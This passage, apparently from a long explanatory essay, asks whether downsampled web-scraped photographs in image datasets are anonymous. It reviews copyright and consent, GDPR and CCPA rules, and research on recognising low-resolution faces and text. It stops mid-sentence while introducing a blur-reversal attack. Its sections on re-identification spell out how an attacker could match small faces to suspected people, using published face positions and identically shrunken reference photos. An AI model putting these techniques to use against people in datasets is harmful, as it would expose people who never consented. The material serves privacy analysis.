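Many photographs on Flickr carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, such as naming its creator. Some dataset makers have used only pictures with such licences, which deals with copyright. But the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, who can license the picture but cannot consent to its use on behalf of the people in it.

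A 2007 dispute concerned this difference. A church youth counsellor had photographed Alison Chang, a Texan teenager, and put the picture on Flickr under a licence that allowed commercial use. Virgin Mobile then used it on advertising posters in Australia. Chang's family sued, but a Texas court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over the Australian company, so it never decided whether the company had needed her permission.

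Prabhu and Birhane call the belief that Creative Commons licences imply consent "the Creative Commons fallacy". They quote the Creative Commons organisation, which wrote that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". The current licences also explicitly exclude privacy rights. In Open Images, a Google dataset of millions of openly licensed Flickr photographs, Prabhu and Birhane found pictures of children that had been included in the dataset without consent, and they checked this with the uploader of one of them.

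Dataset licences also cause confusion. CommonPool has a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, but Hong and colleagues point out that it covers only the table of web addresses and captions, so it grants no rights in the pictures.

The common open licences require anyone who shares shrunken copies of a photograph to credit its creator, usually with a link to the original, and that link leads back to the full-size picture. Removing the link would better protect Ben's privacy, but may break the terms under which Ana let people share her work.

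### What counts as personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It applies even when that information is on a public web page. In *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns organisations that regulators will not accept that scraped data are exempt because they were "publicly available".

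In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a detailed account of the test for identifiability in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which may change after public consultation. Under the draft, a picture of a person relates to that person because of what it shows. Identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently, which does not require a name. In the board's example, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, and that is enough to identify them. A picture too small to show a face may still show such a combination.

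Data can be anonymous even if some chance of identification remains, but that chance must be insignificant in practice. The test considers only the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This excludes means that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work, as well as illegal means, unless there is evidence that people would use them anyway. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, and recommends that holders of anonymised data reassess the data periodically.

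Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data can be personal for the agency, which can match the codes to names, but not necessarily for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so.

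The ruling gives some support to the view that small images may be anonymous for a student who receives only those images and has no reasonable way to find out who is in them. The same images are still personal data for a laboratory that has the originals.

The support is limited, however. In the same case, the court held that the agency should have told commenters who would receive their comments. That duty arose when the agency collected the comments, which were personal data for the agency at the time. The EDPB also draws on the ruling to warn that if a holder is likely to give data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data become personal for both. Anyone who puts small images on the open web must therefore consider everyone who might download them. For a press release, the court has included investigative journalists, who are better than most people at identifying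 someone.

### Legal grounds for scraping, and the research provisions

Anyone who handles personal data under the GDPR needs one of six legal grounds, of which consent is the best known. The EDPB published draft guidelines on web scraping in July 2026. According to *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the EDPB thinks consent is unlikely to be available to scrapers because they have no contact with the people concerned. Making data public does not amount to consenting to scraping. The EDPB considers "legitimate interest" a more promising ground, which requires the organisation to weigh its purpose against the effect on those people.

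The EDPB's web scraping guidelines are about private organisations that train generative models, as Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026) explains. A university laboratory training an image classifier is therefore not their main subject, but it still needs a legal ground. The guidelines also cover companies that acquire a ready-made dataset, and Sidley notes that these companies are responsible for their own use of it, whatever the original scraper did.

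Organisations must normally also tell people that they hold data about them. That is hardly feasible for a million strangers, and Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026) describes an exemption from telling each person directly. The exemption has strict conditions, and an organisation that relies on it must publish certain information instead.

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research. It presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose for collecting the data. Matheson's *EDPB publishes Draft Guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research* (2026) lists this presumption among the main points of another EDPB draft. Researchers can also refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair their work. Ravia and Hammer's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026)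 reports that the draft applies to companies as well as universities, and that it offers six factors for deciding whether a project is scientific research.

Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to use no more personal data than they need, and to use data that no longer identify anyone if the research can be done that way. A researcher whose experiment works equally well at 64×64 pixels therefore has a legal reason to prefer the small images. Shrinking images is a useful safeguard under the GDPR, but the regulation may still apply to the small images.

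### Is a shrunken photograph anonymous?

The EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymity. Data that meet all three can safely be considered anonymous, but if they fail any one, they need further examination.

The first, No Record Isolation, requires that the data contain no combination of values unique to one person. Small images almost always fail this, because even a 16×16 colour picture consists of 768 numbers, and two photographs of different people will practically never match on all of them. This failure alone does not make the picture personal data, since a unique set of pixels is not enough to identify Ben.

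The second criterion, No Linkage, is harder to meet. A dataset is likely to meet it if its information is not recorded anywhere else, as with answers to an opinion poll. A web-scraped photograph was on at least one website, often with a caption, and may still be there. If someone can match the small copy with the original by reasonable means, whatever identifies Ben on Ana's page also identifies him in the dataset.

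The third, No Inference, requires that nobody be able to learn anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. Whether this holds depends on the picture. A blur on a beach may reveal nothing about Ben, but the same blur in a category of pornographic images would reveal a lot about anyone a viewer could link to it.

Low resolution counts in favour of anonymity. The EDPB lists the resolution of the data, meaning its level of detail in general, among the factors that affect re-identification. Its example is a full date of birth compared with a year of birth. But it treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If shrinking the images made 99.9% of the roughly 560,000 faces in ImageNet-1k unidentifiable, about 560 would still be identifiable, and the researcher would have to treat the whole dataset as personal data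 or separate those pictures from the rest.

Downsampling does not by itself anonymise photographs. It might make a particular picture anonymous, for example if the face covers three pixels, nothing else in the scene is distinctive and the original is no longer on the web. But anyone who calls a dataset anonymous would have to show anonymity across the whole dataset, which would be very difficult with photographs from the web.

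The GDPR applies to making the small copies even if the copies themselves are anonymous. Software has to read a full-size photograph to shrink it, and the EDPB states that the GDPR covers the act of anonymising personal data. The researcher therefore needs a legal ground for both the download and the shrinking. Anonymising the photographs immediately and then deleting the originals counts in the researcher's favour when a regulator weighs a claim of legitimate interest.

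The next table applies the draft guidelines to some common situations. No court has ruled on shrunken photographs from a scraped dataset, so the right-hand column is an interpretation of the rules, not settled law.

| What the researcher does | Does the researcher process the originals? | Are the small copies personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads full-size pictures, shrinks them and keeps both | Yes | Yes, where the originals show identifiable people |
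| Shrinks the pictures and deletes the originals, but keeps the web addresses | Yes | Probably, at least while the links work |
| Shrinks the pictures and deletes the originals, addresses and captions | Yes | Possibly, depending on what the pictures show and whether anyone can find the originals |
| Downloads ready-made small images | No, but whoever made them did | Possibly, judged by what this researcher could find out |
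| Puts small images on the open web | Only if the researcher made them | More likely, because anyone might try to identify the people |

### The proposal to change the EU's definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data by adding a test that depends on who holds the information. The two main EU data protection bodies say this goes further than the 2025 ruling, and Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* (2026) describes their opposition as a "red line". Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads one of the bodies, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

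The member states rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), shows that these rules were meant to cover, among other things, passing coded data to someone who could identify the people in it.

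The position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, with safeguards. The campaign group noyb called these provisions "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). None of this is law yet. When White wrote, the European Parliament had not settled its own position, and negotiations could not start until it had.

The Commission's definition would have been most useful to someone who receives small images without web addresses or captions, since they could more easily have argued that the images were not personal data for them. It would have been less useful to someone who starts from a list of web addresses, because they can open the links.

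### California's exemption for publicly available information

The California Consumer Privacy Act takes almost the opposite approach to public pictures, excluding "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers government records, information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, and information passed on by someone who received it from that person, if the person had not restricted it to a specific audience.

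Ben was asleep when Ana took the picture, so he probably did not disclose anything to her. A company could still argue that the photograph is exempt because the company reasonably believed Ben had made it public himself. That argument would be harder to make if Ana had shared her album only with friends. The exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge, such as a face template for recognising someone. The act applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in personal data, so it does not bind most university researchers.

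Where the exemption applies, the company can use the full-size picture, so shrinking it makes no legal difference. Where it does not apply, the questions about identifying people are much the same as in Europe. Hong and colleagues criticise exemptions of this kind in several privacy laws. They found passports and résumés in CommonPool, and they argue that legislators should rethink what "publicly available" means so that the term no longer protects indiscriminate scraping. Ben's case supports their argument, because a company could claim the exemption for a picture that only thirty friends have seen.

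They also argue for regulating datasets at the source, since one dataset can be used to train many models. The current safeguards at that stage are weak. Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask automated programs to stay away, and Common Crawl respects it. But CommonPool's links come from pages archived between 2014 and 2022, before many sites began to refuse AI scrapers. Its download script respects refusals attached to individual images but does not check each site's current robots.txt file, so a website that has since refused all AI scraping may still have its images downloaded the next time someone runs the script.

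### Keeping copies and handling illegal images

A researcher who only needs small images can reduce the risk with a download script that shrinks each picture as it arrives and never saves the original. Deleting captions, web addresses and Exif records also helps, if the experiment doesn't need them. Someone who keeps the full-size pictures has to control who can open them and decide when to delete them. Sharing the pictures is riskier than keeping them, because recipients are under no practical pressure to delete their copies when a picture turns out to be private.

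Merely possessing abuse images can be a crime. In the United States, federal law makes no general exception for research and sets no minimum resolution. Its narrow defence covers someone who finds fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them without showing them to anyone except the police. Someone who downloaded LAION-5B before its withdrawal should not search it for abuse images out of curiosity, or send a suspicious picture to a colleague for a second opinion. Child-protection hotlines, like the Canadian centre that worked with Thiel, can legally examine such material.

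Small images can make this problem harder to detect. 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn in full in 2020, and its creators gave the size of the images as a reason. They wrote that people had difficulty recognising what many of the 32×32-pixel pictures showed, so even manual checks could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one.

### Removal requests and withdrawn datasets

Under the GDPR, Ben can ask a researcher to erase his picture, subject to the research exception, but he first has to know that it is in the dataset. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, works with a tool that lets people search for their data and have it removed. Hong and colleagues object that this leaves the work to people who mostly don't know they are in the dataset.

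A researcher who has deleted the captions and web addresses may be unable to tell which picture is Ben's. Under the GDPR, researchers need not collect extra information just to identify someone, but they must deal with Ben's request if he supplies something that identifies his picture. He could send the original photograph, and the researcher could shrink it in the same way and look for a match. Finding one would also be evidence that the small images were never quite anonymous.

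When a dataset's creators withdraw it, copies usually stay in circulation. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) followed two datasets of images of people that their creators had taken down in 2019: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with millions of photographs of celebrities and other people, and DukeMTMC, surveillance video from a university campus. Researchers kept using both, partly through copies on other websites and partly through new datasets made from them.

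80 Million Tiny Images also survives in part. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most popular datasets for teaching and quick experiments, are small subsets of it. CIFAR-100's hundred categories include baby, boy, girl, man and woman, each with 600 pictures. These 3,000 pictures are 32×32 pixels, and people have continued to use them largely without interruption since the full collection was withdrawn.

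### Ethics boards and conference rules

Ethics boards at American universities review research on human subjects, but they often have no authority over research that uses scraped images. Under federal rules, research involves human subjects if the researcher interacts with people or uses identifiable private information about them. Downloading public photographs involves no interaction, and a board may decide that the photographs are not private information. Even if it decides that they are, the rules exempt research that reuses publicly available identifiable information.

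The rules thus build in the public-data defence, and a board's decision that a project needs no review is little evidence that the project is harmless. Prabhu and Birhane want such boards to be mandatory for creating large image datasets. Review would then happen while the creators can still leave pictures out, though the boards would need different rules.

Conferences have set some expectations for how authors use and release datasets. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked authors to state the licence and terms of use of any dataset they used. Authors who released scraped data had to describe how they had avoided releasing unsafe images, and those who released new datasets were expected to discuss whether and how they had obtained consent. The conference's code of ethics also tells authors not to use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn,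 except to audit or criticise it. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, has encouraged but not required authors who use an existing public dataset to find out how its creators obtained consent.

These rules require more of people who make datasets than of people who train on them, and an author who uses downsampled ImageNet can usually comply in a few sentences. An accurate statement would give the source and version of the images, say that they include people who did not consent, and describe the low resolution as a way of reducing detail. It should not call the images anonymous or de-identified, terms the EDPB tells organisations to avoid if anyone in the data is still identifiable.

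## Whether people can be recognised in small images

Premise 2 of the low-resolution argument is that nobody can identify the people in a small image or read private details about them. Whether a face can be recognised depends less on the size of the image than on how many pixels cover the face after shrinking.

Researchers usually measure the size of a face in an image by inter-pupillary distance, the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes, which is about 45% of the face's width. Shrinking a photograph from 500 pixels wide to 64 multiplies every length in it by 0.128. A face 60 pixels wide, perhaps of someone standing across a room, ends up about 8 pixels wide, with the eyes 3 to 4 pixels apart. A face 300 pixels wide, as in a portrait, ends up about 38 pixels wide, with the eyes about 17 pixels apart.

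| Width of the shrunken photograph | 60-pixel face: new width | 60-pixel face: between the eyes | 300-pixel face: new width | 300-pixel face: between the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 27 | 12 | 134 | 60 |
| 64 | 8 | 3.5 | 38 | 17 |
| 32 | 4 | 1.7 | 19 | 9 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 |

The face in the portrait is slightly wider, in pixels, at 16×16 than the distant face is at 64×64. A dataset's resolution alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular person in it is recognisable.

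### What people can recognise

In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested 100 untrained students and university staff on 320 pairs of police mugshots. One picture in each pair was clear, with about 100 pixels between the eyes. The researchers shrank the other until the eyes were 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it so both appeared at the same size. Participants had about 15 seconds to say whether the pictures showed the same person, and could answer no, probably not, unsure, probably yes or yes.

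The researchers chose hard pairs, using ArcFace, a popular face recogniser, to find different people who looked alike and pictures of the same person that looked different. They also tested ArcFace on the shrunken pairs.

| Pixels between the eyes | People: correct | People: certainty | ArcFace: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
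| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty score counts a yes or no as fully certain, a "probably" as half certain and "unsure" as zero. It hardly changed between 30 and 10 pixels, while accuracy fell to about chance. "Unsure" never counted as correct, so the 35.9% accuracy at 5 pixels does not necessarily mean that people did worse than guessing. Someone who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the pairs and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average.

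The low score at 30 pixels is probably due more to the difficulty of the pairs than to the shrinking of the images. Most people are poor at matching strangers' faces even in good photographs. In the Kent Face Matching Test, which Merino and colleagues use as a baseline, untrained people compared passport-style pictures with student ID photographs taken months apart and got 66% right. Training helps only when the pictures are clear enough. In another study that Merino and colleagues review, 17 forensic experts were 94 to 99% accurate on the clearest pictures and 45 to 54% accurate on the poorest.

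ArcFace did far better than people at every size except the smallest. With the eyes 10 pixels apart, it judged 61 of 64 pairs correctly, while the participants did about as well as chance. A researcher who concludes that small images are anonymous after recognising nobody in them is therefore relying on a weaker test than ArcFace. *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* draws this conclusion about its 16×12 video, calling it "properly anonymized" because the researchers could not tell the faces apart by eye.

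People do much better with faces they know. *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (Li, Flynn and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which four police "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces, were 93% accurate at matching pictures of celebrities only 30×45 pixels in size. The eyes would be about 13 pixels apart in such a picture if the face filled the width. The comparison with Merino and colleagues' participants is not fair, because the officers were unusually talented and nobody had chosen the pairs to mislead a recogniser. But Li and colleagues also report six experiments in which accuracy rose with both the viewer's familiarity with the celebrity and the resolution. Smoothing the small pictures and averaging a group's answers also improved recognition.

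A stranger might not recognise Ben in a small copy of Ana's photograph of him asleep on the beach, even at a size where his friends still would. Those friends, or an employer or former partner, may be the people he least wants to find the picture.

### How software matches small faces

A face recogniser turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, often 512, called an embedding. Its developers train it on hundreds of thousands or millions of photographs so that pictures of the same person get similar lists and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. The software can compare two faces and treat them as a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. It can also compare one face, the probe, with a gallery of named people and rank them by their similarity to it.

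Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, tested whether a person in a small image can be found in a set of larger ones. They took the most recent mugshot of each of several thousand people, shrank it from 224 pixels a side to 84, 56, 42 or 28, and searched for the same person among older, full-size mugshots. As the recent mugshot shrank, its similarity to photos of the right person fell, while its similarity to photos of other people barely changed. At 28×28, the face recognition model ArcFace ranked the wrong person first for more than 10% of the women, and made this mistake less often with men.

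Bhatta and colleagues offer this as a warning to police, and a search that names the wrong woman more than one time in ten is a poor basis for an arrest. The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that small images hide identity, because the first name on the list was usually right. The conditions did favour the software, since everyone in the probes was also in the gallery and the researchers supplied faces already located and straightened.

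A face recogniser with its usual settings can fail to match small faces even when its similarity scores would still help identify them, because shrinking a face lowers its similarity to other photographs of the same person. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) set a similarity threshold that accepted 1% of different-person pairs in a standard collection of photographs. When they shrank faces to 14 or 7 pixels, more than nine in ten same-person pairs fell below it. A phone that unlocks by face would usually reject its owner under those conditions. But someone trying to identify a small face can lower the threshold, or ignore it and see which person scores highest.

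Tests of face recognition on balanced sets of pairs use a threshold that suits the small faces. The usual set is 6,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web photographs. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing gives 50%. *Low-Resolution Object Recognition with Cross-Resolution Relational Contrastive Distillation* (2024) reports that ArcFace is right on 99.82% of these pairs at 112×112 pixels and on 92.30% at 16×16. The researchers' own recogniser, trained for 16×16 faces, reached 95.25%.

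Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Low-Resolution Face Recognition via Bridge Distillation*, got lower figures from the same test at the same size. Five recognisers trained on clear faces scored between 75.6% and 88.0%, with ArcFace at 86.3%. The difference presumably comes from software versions and face cropping, so no single figure for 16×16 deserves much weight. All the figures are well above chance, even though a face that fills a 16×16 square has its eyes only about 7 pixels apart.

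### Shrunken photographs and distant cameras

Much research on low-resolution faces concerns surveillance cameras, and its results look better for premise 2. The best recent recogniser is probably the one in *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026), which passes different parts of the face to different sub-networks, so that one can specialise in the eyes and nose and another in smooth areas such as cheeks. On TinyFace, a collection of faces that were already small when the camera captured them, typically around 20×16 pixels, its top match was correct 76.18% of the time. On a harder test, which matched surveillance video of 202 people against other surveillance video, the figure was 44.81%. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) reports that the accuracy of recent methods is around 25 to 50% lower on surveillance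 collections than on standard ones.

These figures are a poor guide to downsampled ImageNet, because shrinking a good photograph does much less damage than photographing someone from far away. Li and colleagues list four things that degrade surveillance images: low resolution, blur, compression and noise (random variation in brightness, which is worst in dim light). Downsampling reproduces only the low resolution, and it actually reduces noise. Shrinking a 224×224 picture to 32×32 averages every 49 pixels into one, which cuts random noise to about a seventh. A face that a distant camera captures at only 32 pixels across gets no such averaging.

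Shrunken web photographs also differ from distant camera images in how the face is aligned. Face recognisers need the eyes and mouth in fixed positions, so software first finds these features and then rotates and crops the face. Researchers can do this to a web photograph at full size and shrink the face afterwards, but with a distant camera they have to find the eyes in the small face itself. An error of one pixel matters when the eyes are seven pixels apart.

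Luevano and colleagues trained several versions of a compact face recogniser, designed for small devices, on faces shrunk to different sizes. The version trained at 28 pixels scored highest on downsampled photographs but lowest on TinyFace, a dataset of faces captured at low resolution. On TinyFace it did worse than the same recogniser trained only on clear faces. All the versions used the same alignment software, so the researchers mainly blame the shrinking, which does not reproduce the blur, noise and compression of a real camera.

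In *Exploring Factors for Improving Low Resolution Face Recognition*, Abdollahi Aghdam, Bozorgtabar and colleagues (2019) tested face recognisers on pictures of 130 people from five indoor surveillance cameras. One recogniser identified the right person 96.0% of the time at a distance of 1 metre, 87.7% at 2.6 metres and 37.5% at 4.2 metres. The faces at 4.2 metres were roughly 32×32 pixels. Bhatta and colleagues had far more success searching for mugshots among thousands of people, although their images were only 28×28 pixels. The two experiments used different software, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

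Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues then improved their result at 4.2 metres by including more of the head around each face and shrinking the clear reference photographs to match the camera pictures. Accuracy reached 78.5% in a test on 80 of the 130 people. Neither change required training on pictures from those cameras.

Someone who wanted to identify a face in downsampled ImageNet could use the same technique more precisely, because the downsampling method is public and they could shrink a clear photograph of a suspected person in exactly the same way. They would not have to find the face in the small image, because ImageNet's team has published the face positions, which anyone can scale down. The main disadvantage compared with the mugshot tests is that many people in ImageNet are looking away, wearing hats or standing in shadow.

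### Software trained on shrunken faces

Most face recognition models are trained on clear images and come to rely on details such as skin texture and the exact outlines of the eyes. Small images lack these details, and enlarging them to the model's 112×112-pixel input size produces a smooth blur unlike almost anything in the training set. Poor accuracy on such images may mean that the identifying information is gone, or only that the model has never learned to use what remains.

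Training a recogniser on altered faces helps to distinguish between these explanations. A researcher takes clear photographs of named people, shrinks them in the same way as the target pictures, and trains a network on the results. Narayan and Patel observed that recognisers rely on broad shapes when a face is small, and training on small faces gives a network practice in using those shapes.

In one common test, software must identify which of 180 students appears in a 16×16-pixel surveillance picture, after training on other pictures of the same students. A 2016 method was right 59.03% of the time, while the specialised 2024 recogniser that scored 95.25% on pairs was right 97.27% of the time. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so shared lighting and cameras may have helped. Even so, the case for 16×12 video as a privacy safeguard relied on recognition of 16×16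 faces being only 50 to 60% accurate, and accuracy on this test is now well above that.

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) gave the classic demonstration in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*. They studied pixelation, which divides a picture into blocks and gives each block its average colour. The picture keeps its original dimensions but contains no more information than a downsampled copy with one pixel per block. Their main test used 66,033 black-and-white photographs of 530 celebrities, each 224×224 pixels. For each block size, they pixelated all the photographs, trained a fairly simple network on most of them, and tested whether it could name the person in the rest.

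| Block size | Equivalent downsampled size | First guess correct | Correct name in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224×224 | 75.49% | 86.06% |
| 2×2 | 112×112 | 71.53% | 83.74% |
| 4×4 | 56×56 | 69.91% | 82.08% |
| 8×8 | 28×28 | 65.25% | 79.13% |
| 16×16 | 14×14 | 57.56% | 72.23% |

A random guess would be right 0.19% of the time. By today's standards, the network was not very accurate even with clear faces, and it gave only about a quarter fewer correct answers when they were reduced to 14×14 pixels.

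McPherson and colleagues also tested 40 people from an older collection of faces. With the largest blocks, each picture had the information of a grid of about 6×7 pixels. The network correctly identified the person in 77 of the 80 test pictures (96.25%), compared with 2.5% for guessing. A face in the 16×12 activity video covers at most 5×7 pixels, which is nearly the same size. The video faces are surely harder to identify, since people move and turn away, but the result shows that people can sometimes be identified at about this size.

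McPherson and colleagues used a discrimination attack, which tries to tell which of a known set of options an altered image shows. The network only has to learn which differences between the candidates remain after the averaging, such as the shape of the hairline or the contrast between beard and skin. It does not reconstruct the face. The attacker needs to know how the pictures were altered and have labelled photographs of every candidate. McPherson and colleagues had about 115 training photographs of each celebrity, which few private people could match, but only eight of each of the 40 people in the smaller test. They point out that the operator of a social network already has such a collection.

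A recogniser specialised for small faces is usually worse at recognising clear ones. When Luevano and colleagues built a version that took 32-pixel faces directly, its accuracy on the clear pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 99.45% to 93.48%. Dilaver and Riggan try to avoid this with an add-on that changes the network's behaviour a lot for poor pictures and only slightly for good ones. The trade-off matters to a company that sells one product for all conditions, but much less to someone who only wants to recognise people in a dataset of 64×64 images.

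An attacker may not need a recogniser trained specifically on small images. On TinyFace, a larger recogniser that Luevano and colleagues had trained only on clear faces identified 71.08% of faces correctly on its first guess, compared with 61.40% for the best compact recogniser trained on shrunken faces. General progress in face recognition therefore weakens premise 2 even when nobody is working specifically on small images.

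### Short lists and whole populations

Naming one of 40 or 530 known people is much easier than finding a stranger among millions, because each extra candidate might resemble the blurred face more than the right person does. Suppose each wrong candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. The probability that the right person ranks first is then 0.999 raised to the number of wrong candidates, which is 84% with 180 candidates in total, 59% with 530, and less than 0.01% with 10,000.

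Real accuracy falls more slowly than this because some faces are more distinctive than others. Narayan and Patel's recogniser reached its 76% on TinyFace against a gallery of about 157,000 images. But weak recognisers quickly produce too many false matches as the number of candidates grows. At 16×16, the best small model that Ge and colleagues trained accepted 80.4% of matching pairs only when it also accepted 10% of non-matching pairs. Among 40 candidates, this would produce about four false matches, which an attacker could check by hand, but among a million it would produce 100,000.

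The gallery of known faces being searched also has to include the person in the image. If it doesn't, the search can only return somebody else, as Bhatta and colleagues point out. The people in ImageNet are anonymous and come from many countries, and nobody has a gallery that is certain to contain them all. An attacker is more likely to succeed with a reason to suspect a particular person, or with a caption, location or piece of clothing that narrows the search.

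Poor recognition can also cause harm. Merino and colleagues describe how Detroit police arrested a man named Williams after searching about 49 million licence and arrest photographs for a match to a thief in a poor surveillance picture. Of the two programs used, one ranked an expired licence photograph of Williams ninth, and neither listed his current one. An analyst still chose Williams, who was not the thief. Trying to identify someone from a small image may likewise harm a lookalike who was never in the dataset.

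### Documents and number plates

Premise 2 is better supported for text. Small print, such as the text of a résumé, is unreadable at 64×64 pixels, though larger characters stay readable at lower resolutions than small print does. A counterpart of the recogniser that reached 95.25% on small faces identified single digits from house numbers correctly 89.33% of the time at 8×8 pixels. If its errors were independent, it would read a whole four-digit house number correctly about 64% of the time. At 8 pixels per digit, the number would take up half the width of a 64×64 image.

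McPherson and colleagues tested even smaller images, using handwritten digits. Their network correctly identified 83.42% of digits at 4×4 pixels and 52.13% at 2×2, compared with 10% for guessing. Each image contained a single centred digit, and the network had only ten options to choose from.

If a credit card fills a 64×64 picture, each of its 16 digits is at most 4 pixels wide. At 83% accuracy per digit, software would get the whole number right only 5 to 6% of the time, and most cards in real photographs are much smaller. A number plate is about a sixth to a third as wide as the car, so even if the car fills the picture, each character is no more than about three pixels wide. Someone who already has a short list of plates could still rule most of them out, as with faces. But shrinking to 64×64 makes most of the passports, résumés and cards that auditors found in CommonPool unreadable to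 anyone without a list of candidates.

### Faces in downsampled ImageNet

None of these experiments used downsampled ImageNet, so any estimate of how many people in it are recognisable must be indirect. By the 0.45 rule, a face must be about 22 pixels wide for its eyes to be 10 pixels apart, the distance at which ArcFace still judged 95.3% of the mugshot pairs correctly. That is 35% of the width of a 64×64 picture, 69% of the width of a 32×32 one, and more than the full width of a 16×16 one.

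ArcFace failed when the eyes were 5 pixels apart. A face has eyes that far apart when it covers about 17% of the image's width at 64×64, 35% at 32×32 or 69% at 16×16. For faces between the two sizes, the results at 16×16 suggest that software can often confirm or reject a suspected identity. For faces below the smaller size, an attacker would probably need a short list of candidates and labelled photographs of each, as McPherson and colleagues had.

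Software could often match a close portrait at 64×64 to a clear photograph of the same person, so Premise 2 is false for these portraits, and it is also false for some at 32×32. It is probably true in practice for most faces in the background of a street scene or a sports crowd, unless the viewer knows the person or has a short list of people it could be.

The published face positions include the size of every face, so anyone could count how many faces fall into each group. If only one in a hundred of the roughly 560,000 faces in ImageNet-1k covers more than a third of the width of its picture, the 64×64 version would contain about 5,600 faces large enough for ordinary software to work with. Testing recognition directly would be harder, because it would require clear photographs of people whose names nobody has recorded, and finding them would mean identifying people who never agreed to it.

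## Whether lost detail can be recovered

According to Premise 3, nobody can recover the detail that downsampling has removed. Arithmetic alone can almost never recover it, but people who restore pictures also use knowledge of what faces usually look like, which software can learn from large collections of photographs. It is harder to determine how much of a particular face this knowledge can recover.

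### Why averaging cannot be undone

In the earlier example, averaging turned a patch with the values 200, 190, 180 and 190 into a single pixel of 190. Recovering the patch from that pixel means finding four unknown numbers knowing only that they add up to 760. With whole numbers from 0 to 255, 2,997,271 patches fit, and the pixel alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. The exceptions are areas of pure white or pure black, which can be recovered because an average of exactly 255 can only come from four 255s, and an average of exactly 0 from four 0s.

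The number of possible originals multiplies with each pixel. If all 4,096 pixels of a 64×64 picture had the value 190, and each replaced four original pixels, the number of possible originals would have more than 26,000 digits. Almost all of those originals would look like television static.

A second small copy of the same photograph helps recover lost detail only if it contains averages that can't be calculated from the first. Someone with a 64×64 copy learns nothing new from a 32×32 copy made by averaging the 64×64 copy's pixels in blocks of four. A copy made with the grid shifted slightly would average different groups of the original pixels and so add information about them, which is why several frames of a video can yield a sharper picture than any single frame.

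Gaussian blur looks similar to downsampling, but in exact arithmetic it keeps all the information in the picture. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours, so the number of pixels stays the same. Suppose four pixels in a row have the values 200, 190, 180 and 190, and a simple blur gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, repeating the end pixels at the edges. The blurred values are 197.5, 190, 185 and 187.5. These give four equations in four unknowns, and only the original values satisfy them. If the computer rounds the blurred values to 198, 190, 185 and 188, solving the equations gives 200.75, 189.75, 179.75 and 190.75, each less than one away from the original. Wider blurs magnify rounding errors much more.

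### An attack that reverses blur but not pixelation

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, tested this difference on the kind of software people actually use to blur pictures. The researchers, who work at Meta, designed a reversal attack, which tries to reconstruct the original content of an altered picture. They assumed that the attacker knows the exact program, its settings and which part of the picture it altered. The attack works as follows:

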